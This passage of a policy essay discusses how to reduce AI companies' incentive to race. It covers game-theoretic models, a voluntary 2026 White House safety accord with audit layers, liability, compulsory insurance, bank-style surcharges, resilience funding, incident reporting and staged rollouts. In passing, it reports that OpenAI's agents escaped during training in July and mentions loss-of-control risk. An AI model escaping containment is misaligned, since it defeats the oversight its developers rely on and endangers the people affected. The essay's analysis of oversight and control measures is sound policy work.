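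Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay their products may be illegally restricting output. Amodei concedes that some useful agreements would need government support. Gan suggests that authorities distinguish limits on research speed from agreements about prices or output, but does not claim that exempting those limits would be harmless.

Inspectors would also have to see inside the data centres, because counting chips doesn't show whether they are being used to serve customers, improve safety or train a stronger model. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," Anthropic wrote in June. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff could often tell these uses apart, but China is unlikely to trust evaluators chosen by American companies.

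### A smaller prize for arriving first

Governments could also reduce the incentive to race without limiting anyone's speed. If the winner's prize in Gan's model fell from half of the labs' combined value to a quarter, racing labs would cut their capability research from 50 to about 8 per cent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. Halving the advantage of arriving early has almost the same effect.

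Rules that made it easy for customers to move their data and software to another AI provider would reduce the reward for being first, because a company that arrived late could still win those customers. A high tax on a single winner's exceptional profits would also reduce it, but a country could not impose the tax on foreign companies that stayed out of its market. Neither measure would reduce the military advantage that governments hope to gain from being first.

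### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later government statements list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of protection that companies should establish:

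1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

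The first layer covers training, so it applies at the stage where OpenAI's agents escaped in July. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties and has no penalties. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

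Gan finds that the accord does not reduce the incentive to race, because each lab still chooses its own speed and gains as much as before by hurrying. Audits could still lower the danger if they led companies to do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 10 per cent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 68 per cent, even with the labs racing faster. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but not limit the labs' speed.

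Gan's model does not cover how well the audits would work, which depends partly on who hires the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Under the accord, each AI company hires its own auditor and need not publish the results.

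The government has since set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October. This gave it 120 days, until February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and planned a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. They warned companies against "delayed notification" but did not discuss new laws or rules.

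On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone independent knew whether its controls worked.

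In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed a stricter rule, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that failed, so no company could release one sooner by skipping the tests. But certification can fail, as the FAA's did with the 737 MAX, and a rule about releases does not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

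Audits would be more useful if they were followed by a limit on how fast companies could advance. If auditors told the government how far each company had advanced, a company would have less time to pull ahead in secret. The accord does not require auditors to report this.

### Making companies pay for the danger they create

Liability can deter a racer even where a shared catastrophe does not. In Tan's model, both players suffer the same loss whoever deploys first, so a larger loss would not make either of them wait. But a court would charge only the player that deployed. In the earlier example, going first was better by 70 and the system had a 20 per cent chance of failing. If a court would make the first player pay 400 for a failure, going first would add an expected cost of 80, so each player would prefer to wait. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that pacing would be easier to sustain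 if firms bore some of society's losses.

Liability works only if the company can pay and there is still a court to make it do so. As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a smaller accident happens, courts also charge the company for the catastrophe it risked. Suppose an AI agent escapes and does damage of 10, and one such escape in 1,000 would do damage of 100,000, which no court could collect. That risk averages 100 per escape, so the court would award 110, with 10 for the damage done and 100 for the risk. The court would need experts to estimate the one-in-1,000 chance, and their estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred. The extra 100 would also be punitive damages of ten times the compensation, and American courts rarely uphold a ratio that high.

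Compulsory insurance can give companies a reason to invest in safety even when they have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. The company in the earlier example has a 1 per cent yearly chance of a failure that would cost others 900, and it could remove the risk for 5 a year. An insurer would charge at least 9 a year without the safety measure and almost nothing with it, so even a company with no assets would buy the measure. If the insurer could not tell whether the measure was in place, it would charge the same either way, and the company would save nothing on its premium by installing it. Insurers therefore need their own inspectors or audits they can trust.

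The American nuclear industry is a precedent for insuring against losses too large for one insurer. Each large reactor must have about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others operate, which AI companies currently lack. But the law caps the industry's liability at that total, so the owners would not have to pay the full cost of the worst accidents.

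Since 2016, supervisors have required the world's most systemically important banks to hold extra capital before any failure occurs. They score each bank by giving equal weight to its size, its ties to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its activity across borders. The score determines the surcharge, which ranges from 1 to 3.5 per cent of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. The 2024 list named 29 banks. JPMorgan Chase had the highest surcharge, 2.5 per cent, and no bank was in the top category. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would normally need at least $70 billion of its owners' money, including a standard buffer. A surcharge of 2.5 per cent raises this to $95 billion.

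The surcharge grows with the harm a bank's failure would do to others, but it gives banks a reason to manipulate the score. Researchers at the European Central Bank found that some banks reduced the activities that count toward the score at the end of the year, when supervisors measured them. In 2024 the supervisors' international committee proposed using averages over the year instead.

A similar charge for AI companies could rise with the number of essential services that rely on one model and the time they would need to replace it. Supervisors would need customer records to calculate the charge. The reserve could pay for ordinary damage, such as a day of lost sales, but it could not make up for millions of deaths. Against a catastrophe, the charge would help mainly by discouraging many services from depending on the same model.

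### Paying for robustness directly

Manheim proposes favouring research that makes systems more resilient. This resembles Bostrom's earlier idea of "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For instance, governments might fund crops that need no imported fertiliser, or radios that work when the phone network fails.

Public money for safety research can also weaken the incentive to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can advance without danger as fast as safety improves, so when safety research speeds up, a firm loses less speed by holding back. In the earlier example, safety improved at half of a firm's full speed, and the firms could get stuck in a race. If safety improved at three-quarters of full speed and the effective hazard stayed the same, constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium. But if the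 hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, and even very rapid progress in safety may not rule out a race.

Funders would have to judge which research helps. An AI tool that finds software flaws protects a power company that repairs them, but it also helps an attacker. Researchers also have an incentive to call any project resilient. A funding agency could ask for a demonstration, such as running a farm's irrigation for a week without the internet.

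Governments already pay for some backup capacity. Countries in the International Energy Agency that import more oil than they export must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and the agency monitors these stocks. Stockpiles are easy to neglect in quiet years. The United States handed out many of its stockpiled protective masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. Someone outside the department that manages a stockpile therefore needs to check how much is left.

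To benefit from varied suppliers, a company has to know whether those suppliers depend on the same supplier. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and to plan how they would leave the critical ones. Supervisors can compare the registers to find a supplier that many banks rely on, which no single bank could do. They may still miss a component that several suppliers share if the suppliers have not recorded it.

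Sharing information about incidents is cheaper than duplicating equipment. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and those who report promptly usually avoid penalties for unintentional violations. AI companies in a race have reason to keep incidents quiet, because a report could embarrass them or reveal their methods to a rival. Confidentiality would reduce those risks, and evaluators inside the companies could check whether the reports were complete. The planned American reporting system and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing will be useful only if companies and governments report near misses as well as disasters.

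### Loosening dangerous ties

Barriers can stop a failure from spreading even if nobody becomes more careful. A software company can send an update to a few computers first and wait before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1 per cent of the machines in July 2024 and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, most customers would get each security update two hours later, which would give attackers slightly more time. OpenAI's decision to run its most advanced training without live internet access is a stronger barrier, but it prevents models from practising on real websites.

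Having fewer partners can be very expensive when failures are rare. In Vié and Morales's model, a producer with 10 partners earns more on average than one with 20 only if links fail more than about 6.7 per cent of the time. The model leaves out losses to people outside the group. Counting those losses would justify having fewer partners at a lower failure rate.

Small reductions in growth also add up. If barriers reduced growth from 2 to 1.9 per cent a year, output after 30 years would be about 3 per cent lower. That would be too high a price for avoiding an occasional day without email, but reasonable if the barriers protected the food supply from a serious danger of collapse. Barriers are therefore most worthwhile where a failure could reach almost everyone and people would have no substitute for what they lost.

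Backups also have to work in practice, which a regulator cannot confirm from a diagram of the network. It could require a bank to operate for a day without its main cloud provider, or a hospital to treat patients without its AI system. Such a drill takes staff away from other work, and a company in a race will be tempted to postpone it. If the regulator sets the same deadline for every competitor, none of them gains an advantage by postponing.
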